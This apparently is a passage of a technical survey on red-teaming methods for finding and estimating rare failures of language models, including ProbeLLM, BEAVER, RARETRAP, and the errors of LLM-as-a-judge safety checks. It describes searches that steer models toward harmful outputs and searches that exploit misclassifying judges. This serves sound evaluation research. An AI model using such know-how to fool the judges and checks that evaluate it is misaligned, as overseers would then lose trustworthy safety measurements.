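A developer cannot tell from a list of failing prompts which other prompts will fail. Without a preimage, researchers look for a general description of the failures in ordinary language. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts by building a tree of test questions. It adds questions on new topics or small variations on earlier ones, favouring branches with many failures or few attempts. It uses only questions whose answers it can verify with help from web searches and code.

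ProbeLLM then uses a language model to describe the error in each response, and clusters these descriptions together with the questions, so that a group can reflect how the tested model failed as well as the topic. To summarise a group, it uses a few typical failures and some unusual ones, and pairs each unusual failure with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs show where the failures stop, which helps keep the summary from being too broad.

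Huang and colleagues tested 12 models. Grok-4.1-fast failed 35 to 47 percent of the questions and GPT-4o-mini failed 56 to 76 percent, depending on which benchmark supplied the starting questions. The search concentrates on questions the model is likely to get wrong, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it fails in ordinary use.

A description that fits the failures already found may not fit new ones. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), one language model describes how the responses of two models differ, and another tries to use that description to tell which model wrote responses it has not seen before. The method also limits the expected share of accepted descriptions that are false. An accepted description still depends on the collection of prompts, so the researchers also test it on prompts from other contexts.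 A description may also combine several clues that tend to occur together, which makes it better at telling the models apart but harder to interpret.

A tester could check a description of joint violations similarly, by running new prompts that fit it and new prompts that do not. Suppose 30 percent of the fitting prompts produce a joint violation, compared with 1 percent of the others, and 5 percent of all prompts fit. The description then covers about 61 percent of joint violations, but 70 percent of the prompts that fit it do not produce one. It is therefore neither an inner nor an outer approximation, and both percentages would change with a different distribution of prompts.

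### Estimating rare violations

If J(x) is 1 in 10,000, then 500 ordinary responses have only a 5 percent chance of including a joint violation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates probabilities this small from 500 samples by changing the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common. The method samples from this altered model and weights each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average weight over all samples, with harmless responses counted as zero, estimates the original model's probability of a harmful response.

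*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead computes guaranteed bounds for a single prompt. It applies branch and bound to the tree of possible responses, always extending the most likely unfinished one. The check can be any fixed rule applied to the whole response, so it can test whether a response breaks every requirement. If the responses examined so far include joint violations with a total probability of 0.3 and other responses with a total probability of 0.5, then J(x) is between 0.3 and 0.5.

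Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. It certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling-based verifier with the same budget. Each guarantee covers only the responses to one prompt, so a slightly different prompt needs a new calculation. Long responses are also difficult, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, for well-behaved models, plain sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero on the probability of a harmful response, and it raises this bound by steering generation towards such responses.

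Another line of research estimates how often a rare output occurs over a whole distribution of prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) introduced a simple version of this problem, in which the task is to estimate how often a particular token will be the model's top-ranked output. Parulekar and Liu compared methods for this on transformers with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They could check the estimates against results from the earlier researchers, who had run about 4.3 billion random inputs for each distribution. Methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. The two methods that used the model's internal activations avoided this, but one consistently overestimated the probabilities of the rarest events, and the other had less bias but more scattered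 errors.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate rare behaviour without access to the model's weights. Their method, RARETRAP, turns 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt, using the vocabulary of a small second model. It runs 1,000 such prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe responses. It then varies the random numbers behind those prompts to produce 900 more whose responses are at least as severe, and repeats the process until enough prompts reach the target severity.

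Each completed round multiplies the estimate by 0.1. For Qwen3-14B, 39.4 percent of prompts reached the target of a response of at least 20,000 tokens after two rounds, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394, or 0.39 percent. The table shows some results for the same distribution of prompts.

| Model | Estimated share of prompts | Prompts run |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 |
| GPT-5.4, very high reasoning effort | 1.3% | 1,900 |
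| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.034% | 3,700 |

The estimates depend heavily on the prompts. Nemotron Nano 9B, a model from NVIDIA, exceeded the limit on 54.5 percent of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on only 0.93 percent of those built from the vocabulary of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against taking these figures as the rates to expect in real use.

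They also measured extreme repetition, which occurred on 0.61 percent of prompts for Qwen3-14B. If one requirement limits length and another limits repetition, the joint violation rate is between 0 and 0.39 percent. Multiplying the rates gives 0.0024 percent, which is probably far too low because a model stuck in a loop breaks both limits. RARETRAP could estimate the joint rate directly if its severity score were the lower of the two scaled scores.

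### When the judge is wrong

Length and repetition are easy to measure, but most requirements on language models need a judge. Suppose a judge detects a share a of real violations, wrongly flags a share b of other responses, and flags a share f overall. The true violation rate is then

(f − b) / (a − b).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, with a confidence interval. If a is 90 percent, b is 30 percent and the judge flags 30.6 percent of responses (f), the true rate is 1 percent. When violations are rare, a small error in b can change the result considerably. If b is really 29 percent, the same data imply a rate of 2.6 percent.

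Errors compound when each requirement has its own judge. Suppose five judges each detect 90 percent of violations and wrongly flag 10 percent of responses that meet their requirement. If their errors are independent, all five flag only 59 percent of joint violations. They also all flag 6.6 percent of responses that break only four requirements. If such responses are 100 times as common as joint violations, about 92 percent of the joint violations reported are false positives. Judges based on the same model may also make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges.

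Judges can miss broken requirements or report violations that did not occur. Harada and colleagues used GPT-4o to check responses to prompts with five writing instructions. It judged that 82 percent of the responses followed all five, but exact checks found that only 57 percent did. It must therefore have approved more than half of the responses that broke at least one instruction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges substantially overstated the number of harmful responses in tests with adversarial prompts. On 6,442 samples that people had checked, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance.

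A search makes such errors more common because it favours whatever the judge scores highly, including harmless responses that the judge misclassifies. Jones and colleagues saw this when they tried neural toxicity classifiers in ARCA's score. The search found text that the classifiers scored as toxic but that wasn't toxic in the intended way, so they used fixed scores for individual tokens instead. Error rates measured on ordinary responses may therefore be too low for the responses that a search returns. A tester can remeasure them by having people check a random sample of the reported joint violations, one requirement at a time. To estimate how many violations the judges missed, the tester also needs a sample of the responses the judges did not flag.
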